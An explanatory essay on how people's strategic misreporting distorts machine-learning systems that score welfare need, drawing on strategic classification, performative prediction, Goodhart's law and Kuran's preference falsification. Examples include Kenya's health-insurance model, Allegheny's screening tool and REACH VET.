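# How strategic misreporting corrupts AI systems that monitor social welfare

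## What AI welfare monitoring is and how false reports reach it

Welfare monitoring means collecting data on people's well-being, need or eligibility in order to decide whether to help, investigate or sanction them. "Welfare" here means both how people are faring and the benefits the state pays them. Governments did this with forms, interviews and home visits long before they had computers. Many now also use a statistical or machine-learning model to turn a person's answers and records into a score, which officials use to decide whom to pay or visit.

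Strategic misreporting means giving false or selective information, or altering recorded behaviour, to change what an authority does. People have a reason to do this when they know that a score depends on what they say. Forgetfulness and careless typing also cause errors, but these tend to fall on both sides of the truth and partly cancel out in a large population. Strategic errors mostly go in one direction and are probably largest among the people with the most to gain or fear.

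### Three systems in use

Kenya's public health insurer, the Social Health Authority, bases premiums on income, but more than 80 percent of Kenyan workers are in the informal sector and have no payslip or tax record. People who register fill in a form about the walls of their house, the source of its drinking water and whether anyone owns a bicycle. A model turns 43 such facts into an estimate of income, and the household owes 2.75 percent of that estimate as its premium. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that reconstructed the model from its training data, traces the approach to the proxy means test, a score that estimates a household's poverty from visible facts such as housing and possessions. Margaret Grosh, a World Bank economist, helped formalise the method in the mid-1990s for countries where few households could document an income.

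When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses the county's linked records to estimate how likely the child is to come to harm within two years. Staff then decide whether to open an investigation, offer services or do something less intrusive. As Allegheny County explains in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff have had the score since August 2016 and are meant to weigh it alongside their own judgement.

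Every month, the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses its REACH VET model to estimate nearly 7 million patients' risk of suicide over the next 30 days from their electronic health records. The department flags the top 0.1 percent, which came to about 6,800 patients a month in 2021 (Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris, *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, 2025). A coordinator at each medical facility receives the list and works with clinicians to contact the veterans and draw up safety plans (Government Executive, *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025).

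### From features to a decision

A feature is a recorded fact about a person that a model uses as input, such as a tiled roof or a recent visit to an emergency room. A label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as "in distress". Training needs past cases for which the developers hold both. For the Kenyan model these came from a 2021 survey of 17,000 households, with possessions and household characteristics as features and consumption per person (the value of the goods and services a household uses, divided among its members) as the label. The model is a linear regression, so its arithmetic fits on one line:

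log(consumption per person) ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₃x₄₃

Each x is a feature and each w is a weight. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the labels, with separate sets for urban and rural households. It treats every answer as true, which was fairly safe in 2021 because no insurance premium depended on what a household told the surveyor. People who have registered since October 2024 are answering similar questions with money at stake.

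The threshold is the score beyond which the authority acts. Some authorities fix it in advance, while others fix a quota, as REACH VET does with its 0.1 percent. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested whether phone records could identify the poorest households in an Afghan aid programme. It set the cut-off so that the model selected 27 percent of the sample, the share that the programme had classed as "ultra-poor". A quota suits a fixed budget, but when one person drops out of the flagged group, another takes their place, so the number of people flagged stays the same. Kenya's premium has no such threshold, so any rise in predicted consumption raises the bill.

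Deployment means running the fitted model on people whose outcome nobody yet knows. After some months or years, the developers retrain it on newer records. Allegheny County introduced a second version of its tool in December 2018, and its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* methodology report (2019) lists changes to both the features and the outcomes the tool predicts. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes REACH VET 2.0, which has 650 features, up from about 60 in the earlier model. Its developers built it on records from 2016 to 2019. The first REACH VET went live in April 2017, so most of those records date from after the department began acting on scores.

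Ground truth is a person's real condition, measured independently of what that person has reason to misstate. Labels often stand in for it, some better than others. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) uses later placement in foster care as its outcome, but adults decide on placement, and a child can be harmed without being placed. In the Afghan study, Aiken and colleagues took the programme's "ultra-poor" list as ground truth. Villagers had ranked their neighbours by wealth, and staff had then checked in person that the poorest met at least three of six criteria. This is more careful than relying on a form, but it still depends on what households and neighbours chose to report. A death by suicide is about as reliable a label as this field has, while a suicide attempt is less reliable because it may go unrecorded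 if the patient tells nobody.

### Two directions, three forms

Misreporting to obtain a benefit usually makes people look worse off than they are. Applicants for Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit with a strict limit on what recipients may own, have an obvious motive to understate their assets. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models applicants to such a programme who decide whether to misstate their assets, knowing that the agency may audit them and penalise a lie. Understating possessions to get a lower premium in Kenya is also misreporting for a benefit, since the reward is a cheaper service.

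Avoidance is misreporting to escape an intervention, and it usually makes people look better off than they are. A mother who stresses her hardship to a benefits office may play it down to a child-welfare investigator. Avoidance is also much harder to police, because people who want to be left alone make no claim for an agency to audit, so auditors have no obvious place to start.

The simplest form of misreporting, in either direction, is a false statement. Schools in Guangping, a county in northern China, have begun to screen pupils for psychological problems with a sensor headband and a set of questions on a tablet, and an AI model checks the readings against the answers. The screening began with more than 2,000 pupils at one school. The local outlet 邯郸新闻网 reports in *广平县 率先运用AI技术为学生心理健康“精准画像”* (2026) that the method avoids bias in pupils' self-reports, but offers no test of that claim.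 The county plans to follow the screening with alerts and interventions, so a pupil who dreads attention has a reason to understate any problems, even while wearing the headband.

People can mislead a monitoring system without lying, by changing the behaviour it measures. The Afghan model used 797 indicators from call records, including average call length, the number of cell towers a phone had used and the size of each credit top-up. If small top-ups counted as a sign of poverty, a comfortable subscriber could buy credit in small amounts. This would be misleading because it changes the feature without changing the person's condition. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) builds a model on that assumption, within the field known as strategic classification. Such manipulation can affect who receives money. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* concerns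 a project in Bangladesh that compared phone-based scoring with other ways of choosing 22,000 households for transfers of $300.

Withdrawal means staying out of a service or database so that no record exists. REACH VET scores only patients with an appointment or hospital stay in the veterans' health system in the previous two years. A veteran who stays away longer is no longer scored, and nobody can tell from the data alone whether the veteran feared being flagged, was healthy, or had moved to a private doctor.

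### Following one hidden answer

In 2024 Yeongdeungpo, a district of Seoul, piloted an automated service that phones residents and asks about their health, money, work and housing. Answers that suggest a crisis trigger further questions, and officials then choose who gets in-depth counselling or a home visit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Smart Welfare Counseling... Yeongdeungpo-gu Uses Artificial Intelligence to Identify At-Risk Households*. In a hypothetical city with a similar service, a high risk score leads to a visit that the resident cannot refuse. Ruta, who is 54 and lives alone, has barely slept since she lost her job, and she no longer opens her post. She has heard that a neighbour ended up in a hospital ward after a visit. When the service calls, she says that she is sleeping well and sees friends most weeks.

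The false report first damages the decision about Ruta herself. Her score falls below the threshold, so nobody visits. The visit might have helped her, though she may have been right to fear it. Either way, the city based its decision on her false claims that she sleeps well and sees her friends.

Next come the labels. The city wants its next model to work from administrative records alone, without a phone call, so it uses the results of this year's calls as labels. Ruta's file now pairs "lives alone, recently lost job, unpaid bills" with "not in distress". One such file changes very little. But suppose that 40 of every 100 people with those features are in serious distress, and that a share h of the 40 hide it. The rate that the model learns is then

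0.40 × (1 − h)

If half of them hide, the model learns a rate of 20 percent. If the city acts on anyone whose predicted risk is 30 percent or more, the whole group falls below the threshold once more than a quarter of them hide, including people who would have told the truth if anyone had called. If the city uses a quota instead, and every group hides at the same rate, the ranking of groups doesn't change and the same people still rank highest. The harm then comes from differences in fear, because a quota shifts attention from the groups that hide most to those that hide least.

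Ordinary accuracy checks would not catch this. Developers test a model by comparing its predictions with labels, so a low score for Ruta would match her false label and count as correct. Distress can also be missing from the records without anyone having hidden it. Meerwijk and colleagues point out that REACH VET was running while their data accumulated, so outreach may have prevented some of the attempts and deaths that the model would otherwise have learned from. They expected that effect to be small. Still, anyone who retrains a model on such records has to distinguish distress that eased from distress that people stopped reporting.

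The falsehood also enters the totals by which officials judge the programme. Suppose the city calls 10,000 residents each year, and word about the compulsory visits spreads between the first year and the second. These figures are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in serious distress (ground truth) | 500 | 500 |
| Those who admit it on the phone | 400 | 200 |
| Those whom staff visit and help | 320 | 190 |
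| Recorded rate of distress | 4% | 2% |
| Official support rate (helped ÷ admitted) | 80% | 95% |
| Real support rate (helped ÷ in distress) | 64% | 38% |

Distress has not changed and 130 fewer people get help, although the official figures show that distress has halved and nearly everyone who needs help receives it. The official support rate rises almost automatically, because staff have fewer cases to handle and the residents most afraid of a visit are no longer counted as needing help. Only the first and last rows would reveal the failure, and the city lacks the ground truth needed to fill them in. A mayor who reads the official figures might well make more visits compulsory.

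South Korea publishes totals of this kind. It searches for households in crisis using 47 types of data from 21 institutions. *Number of People Identified and Supported in Welfare Blind Spots Increases 44-Fold* (Park, 2026) reports that the search identified 1.37 million people in 2025, up from 110,000 in 2015, and that the share who received support rose from 16.0 to 63.9 percent. Residents have less control over linked records than over a phone interview, and widespread hiding would not by itself increase the number found. But neither the number found nor the share supported covers the people in crisis whom the system missed. The choice of total also matters, because hiding lowers a count of people found but makes a support rate or a falling rate of distress look better than it is.

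### Goodhart's law and the people who misreport

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of this observation, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes, usually cited to *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). Campbell's law holds that the more heavily decisions depend on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the processes it is meant to monitor.

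*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that go by this name, two of which matter for Ruta's city. In the "regressional" variant, a score equals the true condition plus random noise, so extreme scores are partly the result of extreme noise. This happens even if everyone is honest, so a wrong score doesn't prove that anyone lied. In the "adversarial" variant, someone whose goals differ from the authority's deliberately breaks the link between score and condition.

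Welfare staff and officials can make false reports too. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which adds nothing to what the pupils have learned and makes the grades a worse measure of it. Similarly, a caseworker with too many files can write "no concerns" after a short conversation on the doorstep, and that entry may become a feature or a label. Officials higher up can redefine what counts as "supported", or send a flattering total to the central government. The South Korean ministry's figures include support rates by region, which anyone can use to rank the regions. Such a ranking gives a regional office a reason to look good, whether or not any office acts on it. Where everybody prefers low numbers, the distortions add up. For example, Ruta understates her distress, the caseworker does not press her, and the district reports few problems for the year.

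### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use mathematical models to predict how people would respond to a scoring rule if they understood it and changing a feature took effort or money. Survey experiments measure how much people misreport by comparing answers that others can trace to them with answers that nobody can. Much of that work concerns preference falsification, Timur Kuran's term for misstating one's preferences in public because of social or political pressure. Field experiments observe how people respond to real rules when money is at stake. Soviet and Chinese statistics provide a long record of misreporting by officials, and administrative records can show where people have altered eligibility data or stopped using services. The newest work tests AI models trained on text from people who censor themselves. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) argues that censorship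 and propaganda make data from authoritarian states more uniform, and that this can affect the output of AI built in democracies.

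## Theory: how people respond to a scoring rule they want to escape

A simple model can predict why Ruta told the phone service that she was sleeping well. She wanted to avoid a visit, and although lying made her nervous and carried some risk, she could give an answer that kept her safe from one. Strategic classification studies models whose subjects change their features in response to the decision rule. It can also show what happens when an authority foresees such choices and adjusts its rule. Here, welfare means how people are faring, measured as distress from 0 to 10, and the intervention is a compulsory visit in a hypothetical city like Ruta's.

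### The game

Brückner and Scheffer set out the basic structure in 2011 as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Researchers in their field were then concerned mainly with spam and computer intrusion. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applied the same structure to decisions about people's jobs, schooling and health. One of its examples is a school that favours applicants from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

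The authority publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects each profile. A person whose true profile is x then presents the profile y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the manipulation cost, which is the money, effort or risk it takes to present y when the truth is x. Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so people change their profile only if they can reach an accepted one at a manipulation cost below 2. The authority's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly by their true profiles, after everyone has responded.

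In avoidance the sign of the reward flips. Let f(r) be 1 if a report r leads to a visit and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be what escaping a visit is worth. A person whose true distress is x gives the report r that maximises

−v·f(r) − c(x, r)

Mathematically this is the same game with "left alone" in the place of "accepted", so most of the theorems carry over.

### Moving the cut-off

Suppose the city wants to visit everyone whose true distress is 5 or more. Each resident gains 1 by escaping a visit and loses 0.5 for each point of understatement, so nobody will understate by more than 2 points. If the city visits everyone who reports 5 or more, people whose true distress is between 5 and 7 will report just under 5 and avoid the visit. Someone at 6 loses about 0.5 by understating and gains 1. Someone at 8 would lose about 1.5 for the same gain, so she tells the truth and gets the visit.

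A city that foresees this can lower the cut-off to 3. A resident at 5 would now have to understate by more than 2 points, which isn't worth it, so she answers honestly. The city then visits exactly the people it meant to. But residents between 3 and 5, whom it never wanted to visit, must now understate their distress to be left alone.

The table assumes that residents are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The last column averages over everyone whose true distress is below 5.

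| Cut-off | In need but missed | Who misreports | Average cost of being rightly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% of residents | Those from 5 to 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 10% | Those from 4 to 6 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0% | Those from 3 to 5 | 0.20 |

The stricter rule does not reduce lying. A fifth of residents misreport under each cut-off, but with a cut-off of 5 all of the misreporters are in need, and with a cut-off of 3 none are.

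*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "social burden" for the quantity in the last column, which is the average effort or money that people who deserve the favourable outcome would have to spend to get it. The paper proves that any rule more accurate than the naive one, once people have responded, also imposes a higher social burden. The proof assumes that looking worse to the authority takes no effort or money, and that looking better takes more the further one goes. Earlier work had mostly recommended the most accurate rule, which in this setting is also the most burdensome of those worth considering.

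The authority can choose an intermediate cut-off. In the table, a cut-off of 4 halves the number of missed cases and imposes a quarter of the burden that a cut-off of 3 does. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. A strict rule would fall hardest on victims who lack the means to change how they look on paper, while a lax one would let people who game it use up scarce supplies, so they recommend a rule in between.

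### When some people can hide more cheaply

So far every resident has faced the same cost of understating distress. Now suppose that for half of them the cost is 1 per point, perhaps because they are bad liars or because the state already holds more records about them. These residents can hide only 1 point of distress, while the rest can still hide 2, so no single cut-off is right for both groups. A cut-off of 3 works for residents who can hide 2 points, but it sends needless visits to those who can hide only 1 and whose true distress is between 4 and 5. A cut-off of 4 avoids those visits, but it misses residents who can hide 2 points and whose true distress is between 5 and 6.

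*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves a general version of this. When one group can manipulate more easily and the authority must apply the same rule to everyone, the authority's best rule wrongly accepts some members of that group and wrongly turns down some members of the other. This holds even if the authority knows exactly how difficult manipulation is for each group.

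They also found cases in which lowering the cost of manipulation for the disadvantaged group leaves both groups worse off. This can happen in the city too. Suppose the city has chosen a cut-off of 4 because it considers needless visits worse than missed cases. Free coaching then lowers everyone's cost to 0.5 per point. The city can now move the cut-off to 3 and classify everybody correctly, but residents of both groups between 3 and 5 bear a higher cost than before to avoid a visit, and those between 5 and 6 whose cost was already low no longer escape one. Whether the residents who no longer escape are worse off depends on whether a visit would help them, which the model leaves out.

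Unequal costs do a different kind of damage when the authority uses a continuous score, as Kenya's health insurer does. Suppose each report r adds w·r to a person's score, where w is the weight, and the person wants a low score. Suppose also that small lies are cheap and large ones disproportionately expensive, so that the cost rises with the square of the lie. The person then maximises

−w·r − (c/2)(x − r)²

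Setting the derivative to zero gives r = x − w/c. Everyone shifts their report down by the weight divided by their own cost. With a weight of 1, three residents might report as follows:

| True distress | Cost | Understatement | Report | Report if everyone's cost were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If all residents are equally reluctant to lie, each reports one point below the truth. The ranking stays the same, and a city that knows how reluctant they are can add the point back. If some are more reluctant than others, the most distressed resident gives the same answer as the least distressed one. No correction would let the city tell them apart, because a report of 3 might come from a calm person who lies a little or a desperate one who lies a lot.

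Frankel and Kartik (2019) build their theory on this confusion in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In their model, each person has a "natural action", which is what they would report if nothing depended on it, and a "gaming ability", which determines how far they shift their report under a given weight. Information is lost only because gaming ability varies between people. If everyone had the same gaming ability, reports would reveal the truth exactly.

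A companion paper, *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), shows that as the stakes rise, reports reveal more about people's ability to game the system and less about their natural actions. It also finds that sharing people's answers with more observers can make those answers less informative for the observers who already had them. Linking government databases can have this effect. If a clinic starts to share its questionnaire on sleep and mood with a child-protection office, parents may begin to shade their answers, and the clinic then loses information.

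Frankel and Kartik's remedy is to rely on the data less. In their worked example, distress and gaming ability vary equally and independently. An authority that fitted its model before anyone had a reason to lie would give reports a weight of 1. By their formula, once people responded to that weight, the average squared error would be 1.00, the same as if the authority ignored the reports and gave everyone the same score. If it kept refitting the model as people responded, the weight would end up at 0.68 and the error at 0.32. The most accurate weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. The refitted weight is the best fit to the data it produces, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit but immediately reduces everyone's incentive to lie.

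The lower weight is hard to keep. Once people respond to 0.59, a new regression gives 0.74, and an analyst who switches to that weight brings the lying back. The best weight also depends on who hides. In Frankel and Kartik's model, people want high scores. If people want low scores instead, the model's results imply that the best weight can be above 1 when hiding is mild and rises closely in step with distress. This is because reports then bunch together but stay in order, so the authority needs to spread them out again.

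### When retraining settles

Most agencies that notice such drift retrain the model on newer data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when retraining works. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data the model predicts. Strategic classification is a special case. In their simulation of credit scoring, people who want to look less likely to default shift each feature they control by its weight divided by a cost, as the three residents do.

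"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two goals. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use produces. Frankel and Kartik's 0.68 is stable and their 0.59 is optimal.

Retraining is sure to reach a single stable model if

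ε < γ/β

where ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ is how sharply the error rises on either side of the best model, and β is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the model or the data change. In plain terms, people must not react too strongly to small changes in the rule. Under a few further conditions, the stable model also lies close to the optimal one. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

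Frankel and Kartik's example can show both outcomes. When distress and gaming ability are unrelated, retraining on data from a rule with weight w produces a new weight of

1 / (1 + k²w²)

where k measures how open the system is to manipulation. With k = 1 the weights run 1.00, 0.50, 0.80, 0.61, 0.73 and close in on 0.68. With k = 3 they run 1.00, 0.10, 0.92, 0.12, 0.89 and end up swinging between about 0.87 and 0.13 for ever. One year the city trusts the answers and residents lie. The retrained model then ignores the answers, so residents tell the truth, and the next model trusts them again. The switch from settling to swinging comes at k = 2.

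Real residents would probably not become honest again so quickly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the basic theory gives the population no memory, so people respond to each model as if it were the first. Someone who has watched a neighbour end up in a hospital ward may keep hiding for years after the rule changes. Extensions of the theory allow for memory, but an agency would have to find out how long the fear lasts.

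Data can also shift because the programme works, as may have happened with REACH VET. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, more of those pupils graduate, which makes the predictions wrong.

### Gaming, recovery and staying away from help

The basic model treats every change in a feature as cosmetic, but some people lower their score by really improving their situation. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a person who divides effort among several activities, some of them gaming and others real improvement, that all affect the features the authority sees. Roughly, a rule can induce a given kind of effort only if no other mix of activities produces features at least as good with less effort. For example,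 if a school rewards test scores, students will either learn the material or drill for the test, depending on which takes less effort to score well.

In 2020, Miller and colleagues explained the distinction in terms of cause and effect. Drinking less may relieve distress as well as lower the score, because alcohol can cause distress, whereas merely telling the phone service that one drinks less changes only the record. An authority that wants to encourage recovery therefore needs to know which features cause distress. A model trained to predict distress does not identify them, because it will use any feature correlated with distress.

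People's choices also depend on how close they are to the threshold. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to it choose manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, over improvement, which is certain to work but takes more effort. Repeated rounds can favour improvement. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which improvements carry over from one round to the next but gaming does not, which lets the authority encourage a wider range of good behaviour. For example, a resident who hides her distress has to hide it again at every call, which she wouldn't need to do if she recovered.

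If some of the change is real, the authority should correct for gaming less. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) modelled people whose true outcomes change along with their features. They proved that, for a single feature, the best cut-off then lies between the naive one and the one that assumes every response is gaming. In the city, the best cut-off would be between 5 and 3.

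Their proof assumes that responding to the rule can only improve a person's real condition. This is reasonable for a job applicant who takes a course, but much less safe when people respond by avoiding services. If emergency-room visits raise a score, one easy way to lower it is to stop going, which leaves the patient sicker. A model that counts only the effort of changing a feature leaves out the harm people do to themselves by staying away.

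### Secret rules and random rules

The game assumes that people know the rule. Few people know the 43 weights in Kenya's premium formula or the 650 features in REACH VET 2.0. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) notes that a rule may be proprietary or too complex to understand, and that people may misperceive even a rule they have seen. But keeping a rule secret may not stop gaming.

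Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy a weak defence because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. People may not need to work out the rules at all. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models people who copy similar people who got the decision they wanted. Residents could do the same by asking neighbours whom the city left alone what they said on the phone, and then saying it themselves.

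Secrecy can also hurt the authority that relies on it. In the earlier example, the city's cut-off of 3 works perfectly as long as residents know it. If the city hides it, residents have to guess. Someone at 4 who believes the cut-off is still 5 answers honestly, and the city makes a needless visit. Someone at 6 who believes it is 4.5 goes to the trouble of reporting 4.4 and gets a visit anyway, and the city now has a false report in its records. Under the published rule she would have told the truth, because lying would not have helped her.

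*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error that results when an authority hides its rule, and gives a condition that guarantees this price is positive. By tracing how small errors in people's guesses about the rule spread, the paper also shows that an authority can fail completely if it designs its rule assuming people know it and then hides it, even when their guesses are nearly right.

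Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied an authority that judges people one at a time and updates its rule as it goes. People cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the authority's mistakes. Depending on the setting, the multiplier is either the number of different true profiles that can pass for the same reported one or a figure that grows with the length of people's memory. That figure is ten if people give each past rule 90 percent of the weight of the one after it.

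These are worst cases, and they assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly. They don't show that every agency should publish its weights. People who don't know that the size of a phone credit top-up affects an aid decision won't change how much they top up to influence it, and Hardt and colleagues acknowledged that some rules may work only in secret. These models also leave out one reason for avoidance, which is that a frightened resident who doesn't know what triggers a visit may decide it is safest to disclose nothing.

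Another option is to publish a rule that includes some chance. Frankel and Kartik note that *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that random decisions can improve accuracy and reduce the burden of manipulation. Suppose the city announces that the chance of a visit is zero for reports up to 4, then rises by 0.5 per point until a visit is certain at 6. Lowering a report by one point now avoids at most 0.5 in expected harm but imposes a burden of 0.5, so nobody gains by lying. The city still misses some people between 5 and 6 and needlessly visits some between 4 and 5, each about 2.5 percent of residents. With a fixed cut-off of 4, it misses 10 percent, and its records contain false reports. The drawback of the random rule is that chance decides between two people in the same condition, which officials may find hard to defend.

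*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) is less encouraging. It compares announcing a randomly drawn rule before people respond with announcing only the odds of each rule. Announcing the drawn rule is strictly better. An authority that hides it may keep making mistakes at a constant rate forever. Even when the drawn rule is announced, randomness helps only for a while. If a person can present any of 10 profiles, and the family of possible rules scores 5 on a standard measure of complexity, the advantage over a fixed rule runs out after roughly 500 cases.

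The disagreement seems to come mainly from how much effort the models assume misreporting takes. Hutton and colleagues give each person a list of profiles that they can present without effort, so even a slightly better chance makes lying worthwhile. In the city's lottery, every point of change in the score takes some effort, so lying isn't worthwhile if the chance of selection changes gradually enough with the score. Which model fits better depends on the feature. Saying "fine" on the phone takes about the same effort whether the person's situation is mild or severe, while changing months of phone records takes more effort the larger the change.

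### People who do not calculate

Each of these results also assumes that people weigh gains against losses correctly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption with three habits from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. People feel losses more than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and overweight small probabilities. A rule that assumes perfect calculation can therefore over-defend, by guarding against lies that people never tell, or under-defend, because people go further than the rule was designed to handle.

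Over-defence is a serious danger for the city, because its cut-off of 3 is correct only if everyone between 3 and 5 lies. Suppose that only a share s of the people who would gain by lying do so, and the rest tell the truth out of principle or habit. With a cut-off of 5, the city misses 20s percent of residents. With a cut-off of 3, it needlessly visits 20(1 − s) percent, all of whom told the truth. If both errors are equally bad, lowering the cut-off makes the system more accurate when more than half of these people lie and less accurate when fewer do.

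Under-defence may be more likely when people want to avoid a visit than when they apply for a benefit. A person who wants a benefit weighs the trouble of lying against a possible gain, and Lv and colleagues expect loss aversion to deter some people from lying. A compulsory visit is itself a loss, so the same bias could make people more willing to lie. If avoiding the visit feels worth 1.5 instead of 1, residents with true scores up to 6 get under the cut-off of 3. People who overweight small probabilities may also lie to avoid a visit that was never likely. Lv and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and real-world datasets, so their results show how such biases would affect a model but not how common the biases are. Field experiments have measured how real people respond, and one of them tested an estimator built to withstand manipulation.

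### Missing labels

Hardt and colleagues assume that the authority can obtain correctly labelled examples before it publishes its rule. Shao and colleagues and Hutton and colleagues go further and assume that it sees the true label after every decision. Lenders come fairly close to seeing the true label for the loans they grant. When a risky borrower games the score and gets a loan, the lender eventually learns of the mistake from the default and can retrain on it.

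Avoidance removes that feedback. When Ruta games the score, nobody visits her, so the city doesn't learn that she was in distress. It discovers the truth only about people it visits, so it will hear about each needless visit but almost none of the missed cases. A department that learns from its known mistakes will therefore tend to raise the cut-off and miss even more people.

Retraining cannot fix this if the labels come from the same frightened people, as they do in Ruta's city. Perdomo and colleagues define a stable model by its fit to the recorded outcomes, so a model that reproduces false labels can also be stable. Frankel and Kartik's regression requires a measure of true distress to compare with the reports. If a city uses the reports themselves as that measure, they will predict themselves perfectly, and the city will return to a weight of 1. Tests of AI trained on self-censored data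 show the effects of false labels in practice.

One of Hutton and colleagues' algorithms gets better data by occasionally accepting everyone, because people who are sure of acceptance have no reason to change their features. The city's equivalent would be announcing a round of calls after which it will visit nobody, whatever they say. In the model, people believe such an announcement, but Ruta might not after hearing what happened to her neighbour.

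## Survey experiments: how much people hide when answers can be traced

Survey experiments could estimate how many residents of Ruta's city hide their distress, which the city's own records cannot show. Welfare in this section means people's well-being, although most of these experiments are about politics in authoritarian states. Political research also includes a theory of why people hide their views, and this theory predicts what an authority will see when they do.

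### Kuran's model of keeping quiet

Rasmusen's (1996) *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* describes a person who weighs three kinds of utility before speaking in public. Intrinsic utility is what she gains if the outcome she wants comes about. Reputational utility depends on how other people treat her for what she says. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what she thinks.

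Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, turned this into a formula. Let x be a person's private view, from 0 (the government's position) to 1 (the opposition's), and let y be the view she declares. She picks the y that maximises

R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is the reputational payoff, which grows with the number of people already on the side she publicly supports. N is the value of integrity, which shrinks as her stated view moves away from her private one. Intrinsic utility can be left out because one person's stated view, among millions, hardly affects who governs.

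Kuran assumes that people end up declaring for one side or the other. Let S be the share of the population openly on the opposition's side. In a simple version, each side rewards its supporters in proportion to its size, and integrity is worth n. Declaring for the opposition then yields S + nx, and declaring for the government yields (1 − S) + n(1 − x). A person speaks against the government once

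S > ½ − n(x − ½)

If n is 0.5, someone with a private view of 0.9 speaks out when 30 percent of people already do, while someone at 0.6 waits until 45 percent do. The percentage at which a person switches is their political threshold. It is low for people who loathe the government or hate pretending.

Ruta's answer on the phone has almost no effect on the city's policy, but it decides whether anyone comes to her door, so the intrinsic term matters again. That term adds to the pressure to hide for a resident who fears the visit and reduces it for one who wants help. Political surveys are therefore an imperfect guide to how much people would hide from a welfare service.

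### Ten people

In *Now out of Never* (1991), his account of the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran illustrates the theory with ten people. Each has a threshold, which is the percentage of the group that must be in open opposition before that person joins:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10 percent. Nobody else will join until it reaches 20 percent, so it stays at 10.

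Now suppose an unpleasant encounter with an official lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10, which lowers the group's average from 47 to 46. She joins the first person, which raises the share in open opposition to 20 percent and brings in the third person. That raises the share to 30 percent and brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten have joined, all except the person with a threshold of 100.

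A much larger change in thresholds can leave open opposition unchanged. Suppose the five people in the original ten with thresholds between 40 and 80 each had a threshold 10 points lower. The average would fall to 42, so the group as a whole would be much more ready to rebel, but open opposition would still be 10 percent.

An authority that records only what people declare would get the same reading before either change, however many years of data it had. If ten years of records all showed 10 percent, a model trained on them would predict 10 percent again. After a revolt, people talk freely about old grievances, and analysts can easily find causes. Kuran wanted to explain why revolts are so hard to foresee yet so easy to explain afterward. He points out that a CIA study in September 1977 judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before the Shah fled. In the spring of 1978,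 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was privately telling associates that the Shah would survive.

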